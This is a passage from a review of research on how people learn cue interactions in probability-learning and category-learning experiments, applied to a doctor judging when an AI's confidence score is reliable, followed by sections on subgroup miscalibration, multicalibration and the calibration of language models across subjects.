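share correct = .5 + 2 × (sum of validity × utilization)

For the indicator group this gives .5 + 2 × .2 × (.16 + .16 + .11 + .11), or about 72%. For the control groups it gives 60% for colour and 57% for shape. If the colour group had raised its use of the interaction from .04 to .2 and changed nothing else, its accuracy would have risen from 60% to about 66%. Always following colour would have raised it further, to 70%.

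The indicator still made a single discovery more useful. A student who realised that size mattered could use it to interpret both colour and shape better. Raising both interactions by .1 would have added eight percentage points to her accuracy, compared with four for the one interaction in a control environment. She would also have seen her new rule succeed nine times in ten. A control student who had learned everything there was to learn would still have been wrong about half the time at one of the two sizes, and might have concluded that her rule was faulty.

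Four experiments by Edgell and Roe (1995), which Holzworth also summarises, provide some evidence against the reward explanation. People used an interaction more when it included an informative single cue than when the informative cue was outside it. If the validities are equal, a perfect predictor would do no better by using the interaction in either environment, so reward in this sense cannot explain the difference. People also used the interaction just as much when no single cue was informative, whereas a simple reward explanation would predict the most use there, because the interaction was then the only way to do better than chance.

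Every environment had three cues, but in each control environment, unlike the indicator environment, one of the three was irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with 595 students, Castellan had found that irrelevant cues lower performance, and that practice reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. The control students may have tried to use the irrelevant shape or colour. The irrelevant cue did not make them use the relevant single cue less overall, but it could have made the interaction harder to find.

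A cleaner comparison would keep a single interaction and make it worth learning. For example, the two colours could have probabilities of .8 and .2 for small figures, and .4 and .6 for large ones. People could then reach 60% accuracy using colour alone and 70% using colour with size, while the validity of the interaction would still be .2. If people used this interaction as much as they used those with an indicator, reward would be the more likely explanation. Without such a comparison, the experiments show that people use interactions more in the indicator environment, but they don't show whether this is because of its familiar structure, its greater reward or the absence of an irrelevant cue.

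### One figure or separate symptoms

In all these experiments, the three symptoms were features of a single figure. Edgell and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with 96 students and symptoms described in words: stuffy or runny nose, diarrhoea or constipation, and fever or chills. The probabilities, number of patients and feedback were unchanged, and fever or chills replaced size.

The students made almost no use of the interactions. Their utilization of the interaction between fever or chills and the nose symptom was .00, and of the interaction with the bowel symptom .03, both with and without an indicator. Their utilization of the nose symptom itself was .06 in the indicator group and .08 in its control group, and of the bowel symptom .15 and .13.

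By the formula above, the students in the indicator group were right about 60% of the time. They could have reached 70% by following either symptom consistently, and 90% by using fever or chills to decide which one to follow. This result fits poorly with both explanations of the indicator's advantage. If people are good with indicators because they know them from everyday diagnosis, they should have done better with real symptoms than with coloured triangles. If they respond to reward, these students should have done as well as those who saw figures, since both groups had the same 20 points to gain. But the students may have used the interactions too little for either influence to show.

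The change from figures to words also altered more than the separation of the cues. The bowel symptom was evidently more salient than the nose symptom, meaning that people used it more at the same validity, and the researchers think this may have interfered with learning the interactions. Their other experiments show that salience can have a strong effect. In one condition of Edgell and colleagues' study of coloured figures, students used shape at .132 and size at only .058, although both had a validity of .2. When the researchers switched which disease the circle pointed to, so that it no longer predicted the disease with the round name, O, the use of shape in that condition fell to .027. These differences persisted after hundreds of trials.

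A less noticeable cue seems to be at a disadvantage mainly when a more noticeable one is present. In a further experiment, each student saw only one cue, which was either very noticeable (whether a triangle was small or much larger) or less so (whether a shape was a triangle or a square). The average utilizations were almost equal, at .242 and .236. An interaction always involves at least two cues, so the less noticeable one can be at a disadvantage.

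Edgell and Morrissey (1992) compared the two kinds of display more directly in *Separable and unitary stimuli in nonmetric multiple-cue probability learning*. They call cues unitary if they form a single whole and separable if they do not. The kind of display made no difference in a task where two cues were informative both individually and through their interaction. In a task that students found harder, one cue was informative alone and the interaction was between two others. Students made more use of the interaction in this task when the cues were unitary, but their use of the single cue did not change. Edgell and Morrissey add that the benefit did not depend on an emergent feature, a visual property that appears only when the parts are combined, such as the symmetry of two matching halves.

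The word "separable" has another meaning in this literature, and the two meanings can conflict. Edgell and colleagues call the colour, shape and size of a figure "highly separable" in their paper on salience, but call the same features unitary in their paper on indicators. Both descriptions make sense. The features form a whole because they belong to one object, but a person can easily attend to a triangle's colour and ignore its size. The relevant difference between figures and written symptoms is whether the cues belong to one object.

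These studies suggest that separating the cues makes an interaction harder to learn when the task is already difficult. The near-zero results with written symptoms probably overstate the effect of separation, because the cues' salience also changed and students were not randomly assigned to the different experiments.

### A confidence number beside a case

An AI's confidence and the description of a case are separable cues in Edgell and Morrissey's sense because they aren't features of a single object, unlike the colour and size of a large red triangle. The doctor sees "90%" beside a marked area on the X-ray, and the patient's age is somewhere in the record. If she learned like the students who were given written symptoms, she would rely on the score about equally for adults and children, even after hundreds of cases with prompt and accurate feedback.

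Her task is harder than theirs in several ways. They had only three symptoms, each with two values, while she has dozens of possible variables. The unitary display helped in the more difficult of Edgell and Morrissey's tasks, so the lack of one may hurt her more than it hurt the students in the easier task. The number is also likely to be the more salient cue, because the software shows it to her with every case, while she has to think of age herself. That is an inference from experiments with shapes and symptoms, in which nobody saw a confidence score.

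Her environment also looks more like the control conditions than the indicator condition, because age changes the validity of one cue, the score. If she also had her own reading of the X-ray, she could use age to decide whether to follow the software or herself, which is close to how an indicator works. Edgell's students had no opinion of their own to compare with the cues, so their results cannot show whether having her own reading would help her notice the pattern.

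What the doctor already knows could also help. Camerer found that the names of the cues, and the beliefs that came with them, were crucial for learning crossover interactions. In an experiment by Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995), 138 students learned one of two configural rules, in which the prediction depended mainly on either the higher or the lower of two cues. They learned the higher-cue rule better when they were predicting something about a human, and the lower-cue rule better when they were not. Edgell's students had no particular reason to expect that fever would change what a runny nose meant. A doctor who has heard that the software was trained only on adults has a good reason to compare its record on children with its record on adults, but she got that idea from what she heard, not from the outcomes of her cases.

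The order in which people meet the cases may also matter. Edgell (1983) ran 56 students through 480 trials, and for some of them an interaction became relevant only after trial 120. They learned to use it, but, in Holzworth's summary, "not nearly as strongly" as students for whom it had been relevant from the start. In a second study with 100 students, the interaction became relevant at trial 40, 80, 120 or 200, and the shortfall was the same whatever the delay. Edgell and Morrissey (1987) found the same pattern in five experiments with 446 students. For single cues that became relevant late, however, the shortfall grew with the delay.

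A software update that left the score reliable for adults but made it misleading for children would produce this sequence. These experiments suggest that a doctor who had used the old version for only 40 cases would adjust more slowly than a colleague who started with the new one, or might never adjust as fully.

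## How a cue interaction could be learned

People in laboratory tasks learn cue interactions, but they usually rely on them less than on single cues of the same validity. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could explain this. They lead to different predictions about whether more experience would close the gap, and about how an AI's mistake on one type of case would affect a person's trust in it on another.

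### Adding up separate strengths

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn that a light or a tone signals food or a shock. Gluck, Bower and Hee (1989), in *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning*, describe its use as a model of people learning to diagnose patients from their symptoms. Each cue has a strength V, and the learner's expectation is the sum of the strengths of the cues present. After the outcome, the strength of each of those cues changes by

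ΔV = η(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, ΣV is the expectation, and η is a learning rate. The part in brackets is the prediction error. Rescorla and Wagner split η into separate factors for the cue and the outcome. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, prefer the simpler form shown here, the delta rule, and point out that it is mathematically equivalent to linear regression.

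Suppose a doctor learns by this rule when to expect an AI to be right. The four cues (high confidence, low confidence, type A and type B) all start with a strength of 0, and η is .1. In her first case, confidence is high, the type is A and the AI is right. Her expectation was 0, so the error is 1, and the strengths of "high" and "type A" both rise to .1. In her second case, confidence is high, the type is B and the AI is wrong. Her expectation was .1, so "high" falls to .09 and "type B" to −.01. The type B case therefore also lowers her expectation for the next high-confidence type A case, from .2 to .19.

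Now let her see many cases from this reference's main example, in which confidence is informative for type A and useless for type B. The strengths settle near .45 for "high", .05 for "low" and .25 for each type, which gives these expectations:

| Case | How often the AI is right | Her expectation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, type A | .9 | .7 | +.2 |
| High confidence, type B | .5 | .7 | −.2 |
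| Low confidence, type A | .1 | .3 | −.2 |
| Low confidence, type B | .5 | .3 | +.2 |

She is wrong about all four combinations, but on average her errors no longer change the strengths of the cues. Type A cases raise the strength of "high" as much as type B cases lower it, and the errors cancel in the same way for the other three cues. Individual outcomes still move the strengths a little, but the strengths keep fluctuating around the same values. The remaining error of .2 in every row is the validity of the interaction.

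No other set of strengths would solve the problem, because when strengths are added, going from low to high confidence must change her expectation by the same amount for both types. The correct change is .8 for type A and 0 for type B, and the rule settles on the average, .4.

### A unit for each combination

Adding one cue that is present only when confidence is high and the type is A is enough to fix this, if its strength is learned by the same rule. The strengths can then settle at .15 for "high", .15 for "low", −.05 for "type A", .35 for "type B" and .8 for the added cue. Summing the strengths of the cues present in each row gives .9, .5, .1 and .5, which are the correct values for all four rows.

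Gluck and Bower made this idea into a general model, the configural-cue network. It has one unit for each feature and one for each pair of features, so a small white square activates the units for small, white, square, small-white, small-square and white-square. The learner does not have to know in advance which pair will matter, but the network needs many units. With 20 two-valued features, it has 40 units for single features and 760 for pairs. If it also had units for all larger combinations, it would need about 3.5 billion. Gluck and colleagues stopped at pairs because the full version quickly becomes unwieldy.

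This network would learn interactions more slowly than single cues, even if both were equally easy to notice. Single units and pair units both help it learn the overall effect of confidence, but only pair units can represent the interaction. If confidence and case type are the only cues, and all four combinations are equally common, the network learns the effect of confidence three times as fast as the interaction. With a learning rate of .01, which Hoppe and colleagues suggest as a default, its expectations after 400 cases would reflect a validity of about .19 for confidence and .13 for the interaction, although both true validities are .2.

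That resembles the human results, but after 1,600 cases the network would have learned almost all of the interaction. The students who diagnosed 400 patients had stopped improving while their use of the interaction was still well below its validity.

### Stored cases and attention

A person could also judge a new case by its similarity to cases she remembers. In Kruschke's *ALCOVE*, a network model of category learning, each remembered case has its own unit, and the delta rule links these units to the possible outcomes. The similarity between two cases is

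s = exp(−c Σ aₘdₘ)

where dₘ is 1 if they differ on feature m and 0 if they match, aₘ is the attention paid to that feature, and c sets how sharply similarity falls with each difference. The model also learns the attention weights from its errors.

A simplified version shows why attention matters. Suppose the doctor judges a new high-confidence answer by recalling earlier ones and weighting each by its similarity to the new case. If she ignores case type, both types count equally and she expects the AI to be right 70% of the time. If she gives cases of the other type a quarter of the weight, she expects 82% for type A and 58% for type B. If she attends fully to type, she reaches the correct 90% and 50%. So she could remember all the earlier cases she needs and still treat the two types alike because she is attending to the wrong features.

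*A model of probabilistic category learning* (Kruschke and Johansen, 1999) extended this approach to tasks with uncertain outcomes. Its model, RASHNL, adds rapid shifts of attention and a learning rate that declines with practice. This decline could explain why people stop improving before they have learned the whole interaction.

### Hypotheses and separate rules

In the models described so far, a learner adjusts her expectations a little after every case. In hypothesis-generation models, such as the one Castellan and Edgell published in 1973, she instead tries out ideas about which cue or combination of cues to follow. She might start with "trust high scores" and later try "trust high scores for adults". She learns the interaction only if she thinks of it and the outcomes then support it.

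A person who keeps whichever rule succeeds most often may not learn the interaction. In the main example, knowing the interaction does not improve her success rate, so she has no reason to prefer the better rule, which includes it. She would have a reason if she also tracked how reliable the rule was for each type of case.

People might also split a task into regions and learn a simple rule for each. Azuma and Cronbach described this in 1966, and Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Kalish and colleagues later studied it under the name knowledge partitioning. Someone using the AI could learn to "follow the score" for adults and "ignore the score" for children. Each rule is easy to learn once the person has made the split, and neither has to include an interaction.

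People can also learn different rules for cases they should treat the same. In Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), experienced firefighters made different predictions about how the same bushfire would spread depending on whether the researchers called it a fire to be controlled or a back burn, which is a fire lit to stop another one. A doctor could similarly learn to trust software differently on day and night shifts, even if it was equally reliable on both.

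Researchers could tell these accounts apart by how a person's expectations change after a surprise. Suppose the AI is highly confident but wrong about a type A case, so the doctor lowers her expectation for high-confidence type A cases. The last column shows how much her expectation for high-confidence type B cases would fall in comparison.

| Account | Can it fit all four combinations? | Change for type B relative to type A |
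|---|---|---|
| Separate strengths, added up | No | One half |
| Configural-cue network | Yes | One third |
| Stored cases with attention | Yes, if she attends to case type | From equal to almost none, as attention to type increases |
| Hypotheses | Yes, if she thinks of the right one | Depends on whether her current hypothesis separates the types |
| A separate rule for each type | Yes | None |

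Brehmer found that two tasks learned at the same time interfered with each other, which suggests some spillover between them. Completely separate rules would not produce this interference, but the average could combine students who had separated the tasks with others who had not.

### Which accounts fit the indicator results

A learner who only adds up the strengths of individual cues would never use an interaction. That model therefore cannot explain why the students Edgell and colleagues studied used interactions, or why they used them more when the modifying cue was an indicator.

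The configural-cue network also has trouble if all its units share one fixed learning rate. Every combination of features was equally common in these experiments, so the errors that drive learning of one effect cancel out for the others. The network would therefore learn how size changes the meaning of colour equally fast whether or not size also changed the meaning of shape. A response rule that flattens out near certainty does not solve the problem, because it could raise the use of interactions in the indicator condition only by lowering the use of single cues, which hardly differed between the conditions.

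The same network also fails to predict a result in *Dimensional information facilitates the utilization of configural information* (Edgell and Roe, 1995), which tested both the Castellan-Edgell and the Gluck-Bower models. As described earlier, people used an interaction more when it included an informative single cue than when that cue was outside it. With equally common combinations and a single learning rate, the network would use the interaction equally in both cases.

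Limited attention explains this second result well. A person has to attend to only two cues if the informative cue is part of the interaction, but to three if it is not. Two cues are also enough when no single cue is informative, and people used the interaction just as much in that condition. Limited attention makes no clear prediction about indicators, however. An environment with an indicator requires attention to three cues instead of two, which should make the interactions harder to learn. But attending to the indicator helps with two interactions at once, and if that benefit were large enough, a model such as RASHNL could predict that the interactions would be easier to learn.

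Hypothesis testing fits the indicator result more directly, because the full rule improves the success rate only when there is an indicator. Separate rules fit it too, because "for small figures follow colour, for large ones follow shape" is a natural way to divide the task. Neither explains Edgell and Roe's findings without further assumptions about which hypotheses or divisions people try first. Edgell and colleagues point out that the Castellan-Edgell model has no mechanism for the effects of salience. No single account explains all of these results well. The evidence is clearest against adding up strengths, and it also counts against a configural-cue network without attention.

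### The same structures without noise

Experiments on category learning also test this. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared six ways of dividing eight figures into two categories of four. The figures differed in three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size. One division, Type II, is a pure interaction. For example, black squares and white triangles form one category, whatever their size. Another, Type III, is an indicator problem without noise. For example, size could determine whether shape or colour decides the category.

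The original study had only six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, repeated it with 120 students. Each student learned two of the problems, so 40 students learned each problem. On each trial, a student classified a figure and then saw the right answer. Students stopped after four consecutive sets of eight figures without an error, or after 400 trials. The percentages below are averages over all 400 trials and count students who finished early as making no further errors.

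| Problem | What decides the category | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | One feature | 1.0% |
| Type II | Two features in combination | 3.2% |
| Type III | One feature shows which of two others to follow | 6.1% |
| Types IV and V | One feature, with exceptions | 6.5% and 7.5% |
| Type VI | All three features in combination | 14.3% |

The students needed 44 trials on average for the single cue (Type I), 85 for the interaction (Type II) and 122 for the indicator problem (Type III). This order is some evidence against the idea that people do well with indicators because the structure is familiar. It does not contradict the results of Edgell's group, because their control environments also contained an informative single cue, which Type II lacks.

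The standard configural-cue network learned Type III faster than Type II, the opposite of what the students did, because three pairs of features reliably indicate each category in Type III and only two do in Type II. ALCOVE predicted the right order because it could learn to ignore the irrelevant feature in Type II. It accounted for 95.5% of the variance in the students' learning curves, compared with about 86% for the other models. When Nosofsky and colleagues prevented it from learning where to attend, this fell to 85.3%.

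In another experiment, students found it easier to learn a problem that no weighted sum of the cues could solve than one that a weighted sum could. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) had them sort six patterns with four two-valued features, and matched the two problems for the average similarity of the patterns within and between categories. Gluck and colleagues simulated the results. A network with single-cue units could not fully learn the problem that no weighted sum could solve, but a network with units for pairs of cues learned it faster than the other problem, as the students had. People evidently do not always need to try every additive rule before they can learn another kind.

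Each of these figures always belonged to the same category, whereas an AI that reports a given confidence is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A student who finds one black square that breaks her rule can reject the rule immediately, and with only eight figures she can memorise the answers. A doctor cannot conclude much from one wrong answer that an AI gave with 90% confidence.

Noise also makes it harder to recognise a better way of predicting. In a noise-free Type II problem, the best additive prediction is 50% for every figure, which gives an average squared error of .25. Learning the interaction reduces that error to 0. In the main AI example, learning the interaction reduces the error only from .21 to .17, so a person comparing the two ways of predicting would need many more cases to find out which was better.

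### Patterning problems in people

Conditioning research uses two standard problems that a learner cannot solve by adding up cue strengths. The first is negative patterning, in which each of two cues predicts an outcome alone but the pair predicts its absence. For example, a patient might react to either of two foods but not to both together. Glautier, Menneer and colleagues explain in *Flexible Configural Learning of Non-Linear Discriminations and Detection of Stimulus Compounds* why an additive learner fails here. If the foods have strengths x and y, both must be positive for each food to predict a reaction. But for the pair to predict less than the first food alone, x + y must be smaller than x, so y must be negative. Adding a separate cue for the pair, with a sufficiently negative strength, removes the contradiction.

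The second is the biconditional problem. Foods A and B together cause a reaction, and so do C and D, but B and C together do not, and neither do A and D. Each food comes before a reaction half the time, so none is informative alone. The problem has the same structure as a confidence score whose meaning reverses completely from one type of case to the other, but without the noise.

Most people can learn biconditional problems, but some do not learn them in a normal session. Livesey, Don and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer of associability and relational structure in human associative learning*, had 61 students learn which pairs of foods caused which allergic reactions. Some pairs formed biconditional problems, while in others a single food determined the reaction. In the last quarter of training, eleven students were still below 60% accuracy on one or both kinds of problem, although each pair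 always had the same result. Choi, in *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, told people which features mattered and asked them to find the rule connecting those features. Biconditional rules were the hardest to learn, and conjunctive rules, which require two features together, were the easiest. ALCOVE again fitted the learning data better than the configural-cue network.

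### Switching between parts and wholes

People may not have one fixed way of learning such problems. In *Stimulus coding in human associative learning*, Melchers, Shanks and Lachnit (2008) argue that people can code cues either as separate parts or as a whole, and that the task, its instructions and earlier experience influence which they do.

Their evidence includes an experiment by Williams and Braker (1999) in which people learned to predict from lamps whether a machine would work. In the first task, the machine worked when either of two lamps was on alone. For one group it also worked when both were on, and for the other group it did not. Both groups then saw three new lamps, A, B and X, and learned that the machine worked when A and X were on together but not when B and X were. When the researchers tested the new lamps one at a time, the first group expected the machine to work with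 A more than with B. The second group guessed, as if they had learned about the pairs but not about A or B separately.

A weak result in the second group could also mean that the first task had confused people. Melchers and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which treating a combination of cues as a whole should help. They measured changes in skin conductance while people learned a negative patterning problem. People whose earlier task had required them to use combinations learned it well, while those whose earlier task had encouraged them to treat cues separately did considerably worse. General confusion would not explain why the people trained on combinations did better.

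Other studies found that people could keep what they learned about a pair of cues almost independent of what they learned about each cue alone. Participants first learned that A predicted an outcome and that A with B did not. They then learned that B alone predicted the outcome. A learner who adds up the cues' separate predictions should now expect the outcome more strongly from A and B together than from A alone, but people still expected it less. Melchers and colleagues explain that a model with an extra unit for the pair can reproduce this only if that unit almost completely overrides the separate cues.

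The form of the cues also matters. In an experiment by Lachnit (1988), people mostly responded to a circle's size and a line's angle as a sum of parts, but to a colour's brightness and saturation as a whole. This agrees with Edgell and Morrissey's finding, from a task with uncertain outcomes, that an interaction can be easier to use when the cues belong to a single object.

There is therefore good evidence that people's coding can change, but what changes is less clear. In a model by John Pearce, each whole pattern has its own strength, and similar patterns share some of it. This model also predicts the result in the first lamp group, so that group may not have switched to coding parts. Melchers and colleagues acknowledge that models with adjustable coding make less clear-cut predictions, which makes the models harder to refute.

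Glautier and colleagues looked for the change directly. Twelve people spent five sessions on either a biconditional problem or one they could solve with single cues, though one person was later excluded for failing to learn. The biconditional group then did better on negative patterning with new symbols. If the pairs had become more noticeable, this group should also have been better at recognising pairs of symbols flashed for less than a tenth of a second, but it wasn't. The researchers concluded that any change happens later, when people interpret what they have seen, but with so few people, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

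The benefit can also be tied to particular cues. In the second experiment by Livesey and colleagues, participants who had all practised both kinds of food problem learned new biconditional problems faster when the foods had appeared in earlier biconditional problems than when they had appeared in single-food ones. A doctor who has learned that age changes the meaning of one program's score might consider age sooner when she uses another program, without becoming more alert to interactions in general.

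In most of these experiments, outcomes were certain, but in some conditions of a study by Mehta and Williams (2002), the usual outcome followed a pattern on only 80% of trials. Earlier training still influenced how people learned the next problem, but less than when outcomes were certain. According to Melchers and colleagues, noise reduced this influence only because it made people learn the first problem less well. A user who has seen an AI's confidence fail in some cases is thus likely to apply that lesson to the next problem only if she has learned the first pattern well.

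### Differences between people

The models can predict the same average result but different results for individuals. A configural-cue network learns gradually, so if people learn this way, those with similar learning rates should all use an interaction to some extent. If people instead test hypotheses or form separate rules, some should use it almost fully and others hardly at all.

*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* (Byrom, 2013) reports that Shanks and Darby (1998) found differences in how people generalize what they have learned. Their participants learned negative patterning problems, in which two foods each cause a reaction alone but not together. They also learned that two other foods each caused a reaction. The researchers then asked about those two foods, which participants had not seen together. Some people expected a reaction, as an additive learner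 would. Others applied the rule from the patterning problems and expected none, and these tended to be the people who had learned those problems well.

Applying the rule seems to take mental effort. In a study by Wills and colleagues, people who did a second task while learning were more likely to add up the effects of the foods. Byrom also cites unpublished work in which people with higher scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning, learned negative patterning better. Emergency doctors often learn about software while doing several other things, so they may be more likely to assume its score means the same for every patient.

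In *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025) fitted three models to each of 174 people, who predicted an alien's reactions to foods over 179 trials. Some foods had their usual effect only 75% of the time. Pearce's model fitted best for 107 people, a Rescorla-Wagner model with units for pairs of foods for 40, and the simple additive model for 27. The experiment studied how people stop expecting an outcome and did not require them to learn an interaction, so these counts do not measure how many could have learned one. The fits were also close, with each model assigning an average probability of about .6 to the responses people made, so many of the 174 could have been matched to a different model by chance.

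## AI confidence that is calibrated overall and wrong for a subgroup

In the learning experiments, researchers designed the task so that the AI's confidence was more reliable for some cases than for others. A doctor can learn such a difference only if her software's confidence really does vary in reliability between patients, which is possible even when its overall record is good.

Suppose the software has shown "90%" on 1,000 X-rays. Of these, 900 were of adults, and the software was right on 840 (93.3%). The other 100 were of children, and it was right on 60. It was right on 900 altogether, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall. But when it shows "90%" for a child, the risk of a wrong answer is 40%, four times the 10% that the score implies.

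The software is overconfident by 30 percentage points for children and underconfident by only 3.3 for adults, because there are nine times as many adults to balance the average. In general, if accuracy is d points below the score for a share q of the cases, it must be d × q/(1 − q) points above the score for the rest to keep the average right. At a score of 90%, accuracy can be at most 10 points above the score, so a group with 60% accuracy could make up as much as a quarter of the cases without lowering overall accuracy below 90%.

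Researchers usually summarize such errors with the expected calibration error (ECE). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that they estimate it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Here the ECE is 0 for all patients together, .03 for adults and .30 for children. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), any division of a test set by topic, difficulty or domain can expose substantial errors of this kind.

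### A calibration curve for each group

The example covers only one score. A calibration curve for group g covers all of them:

log-odds of being correct = b_g + w_g × log-odds of the stated confidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 for a confidence of 50% and 2.2 for 90%, where the odds are 9 to 1. The AI's confidence is calibrated for a group with b = 0 and w = 1. Medical statisticians adjust the same two numbers when they adapt a risk model to new patients. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* does this for a British model in the Netherlands.

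Changing b multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor at every score. If w is 1, the AI is overconfident throughout the group when b is negative and underconfident when b is positive. Changing w alters how much the odds differ between high and low scores. If w is 0, the score doesn't help predict which answers in that group are right. If w is negative, answers with higher scores are less likely to be right.

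Either kind of change could explain why the software is right for only 60% of children at a score of 90%, but the two have different consequences at other scores:

| Stated confidence | Chance of being right if b = −1.79 and w = 1 | Chance of being right if b = 0 and w = .18 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 50% |
| 70% | 28% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 99% | 94% | 70% |

In the middle column, the odds of a right answer are always a sixth of what the score implies, so a doctor who knew this could correct for it. In the last column, even an answer with a score of 99% has only a 70% chance of being right.

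On the log-odds scale, a difference in b between groups is a main effect of group, and a difference in w is an interaction. In percentage points, a difference in b alone can also look like an interaction, for the reason given earlier.

A difference in accuracy between groups is separate from a difference in calibration. If the software is right for 93% of adults and 60% of children, and its scores average 93% and 60%, it may be perfectly calibrated for both. If it is right for 80% of each group but shows "80%" for every adult and "95%" for every child, it is equally accurate for both groups but calibrated only for adults.

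### Why such groups arise

One reason is that the training data may contain few cases from the subgroup, which leaves the software little from which to learn the answers or how often it will be wrong. The chest X-ray program is an extreme example, because its training images all came from adults. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites work from 2022 that found worse calibration in languages with few digital resources and in those structurally distant from English.

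People also use AI on new kinds of input. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues described earlier, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 2 of the 42 open conjectures it had given itself a 50% to 59% chance of solving, and 3 of the 8 it had put at 80% to 89%. In the four confidence bands with more than one problem, the stated odds were about 8 to 30 times the actual odds of success. But success was more common in the higher bands, so most of the error was in b.

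Confidence may also change less than accuracy as questions get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. This pattern, which people also show, is called the hard-easy effect. It was much weaker in the five reasoning models than in the six others. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds too little to difficulty. When a test mixes hard and easy questions, overconfidence on the hard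 ones and underconfidence on the easy ones can then cancel out in the overall average.

Sometimes the relevant feature is missing from the model's input. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* fitted a model of death in hospital to 487 stroke patients in northern Israel. The model used age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation, but not whether the patient was Jewish or Arab. It predicted 41 deaths and 41 occurred, as expected on the data used to fit it. But it predicted fewer deaths than occurred among Jewish patients (25.4 against 31) and more than occurred among Arab patients (15.6 against 10). The two groups' calibration curves showed no detectable difference in slope (p = .751) and a barely significant difference in level (p = .048), which suggests a shift in b. With so few deaths, the result for either group alone is compatible with perfect calibration.

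Recalibration may not fix this problem. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Both methods use only the score, so an adult and a child who had the same score before will have the same score afterwards. In the opening example, the pooled data show no error to correct at 90%. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) found that both methods improved the overall calibration of language models but often worsened it for cases that had been well calibrated.

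### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

Calibration within groups is ordinary calibration applied to each group separately:

P(correct | score = s, group = g) = s for every score s and every group g

Checking groups one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Suppose these are the shares of right answers among X-rays with a score of 80%, and that the four combinations are equally common:

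| | Fixed machine | Portable machine | Both machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Children | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All patients | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The score is right on average for adults, children, fixed machines and portable machines, but it is 10 points off for every combination of age group and machine type. A developer would have to check each combination separately, such as children on portable machines, to find the error.

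Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration for overlapping groups like these. The developer chooses a collection of groups and a tolerance α. A predictor is multicalibrated if, in every group, the cases given a predicted probability v have an average true probability within α of v. The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group because some predicted values are too rare to check. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to the reliability of a language model's answers, using topics as an example of groups. If medicine is one of the groups, the predictions must be trustworthy on average for medical questions.

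The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. Each group must be large enough, and a computation of limited complexity, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, must be able to identify its members from the available data. The groups need not correspond to age, sex or any other familiar category. A richer collection gives more protection, but small groups and tight tolerances can require a larger predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the predictor's size that doubles when the smallest group is half as large and grows sixteenfold when the tolerance, α, is halved.

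An AI's confidence can't be calibrated for every conceivable group unless its predictions are perfect. The cases it gets wrong form a group, and any confidence above 0 is too high for them, but nobody can pick them out in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast was much too high for the two dry days, but the forecaster made no mistake if nothing distinguished those days beforehand.

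The guarantee also applies only to averages. A bank's algorithm could give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that is the community's true average, the algorithm is calibrated for the community, but it hurts the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this only if one of the groups in the collection separates those members from the rest.

### Language models by subject, question type and language

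The clearest figures by subject come from an older model. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, on multiple-choice questions and asked it to state its confidence. These are the results for five of the nine subjects, with one of five wordings of the prompt:

| Subject | Questions | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 717 | 19.5% | .135 |
| Economics | 844 | 25.4% | .115 |
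| Mathematics | 1,351 | 26.3% | .204 |
| Engineering | 969 | 61.0% | .492 |
| Law | 1,101 | 61.2% | .472 |

The model was about equally accurate in economics and mathematics, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large in mathematics. Between economics and law, both accuracy and calibration differed. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 86% in both economics and law. A user would then have been unable to tell from the average confidence that the model got a quarter of its answers wrong in economics and more than three-fifths wrong in law.

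Calibration can differ even more between question types. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and reports an expected calibration error of .014 on school mathematics problems and .380 on short factual questions. These figures compare confidence with the model's expected success rate on a question, not with a single answer. The models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across all question sets. They were overconfident on 86 logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on 995 science questions and 173 reading questions.

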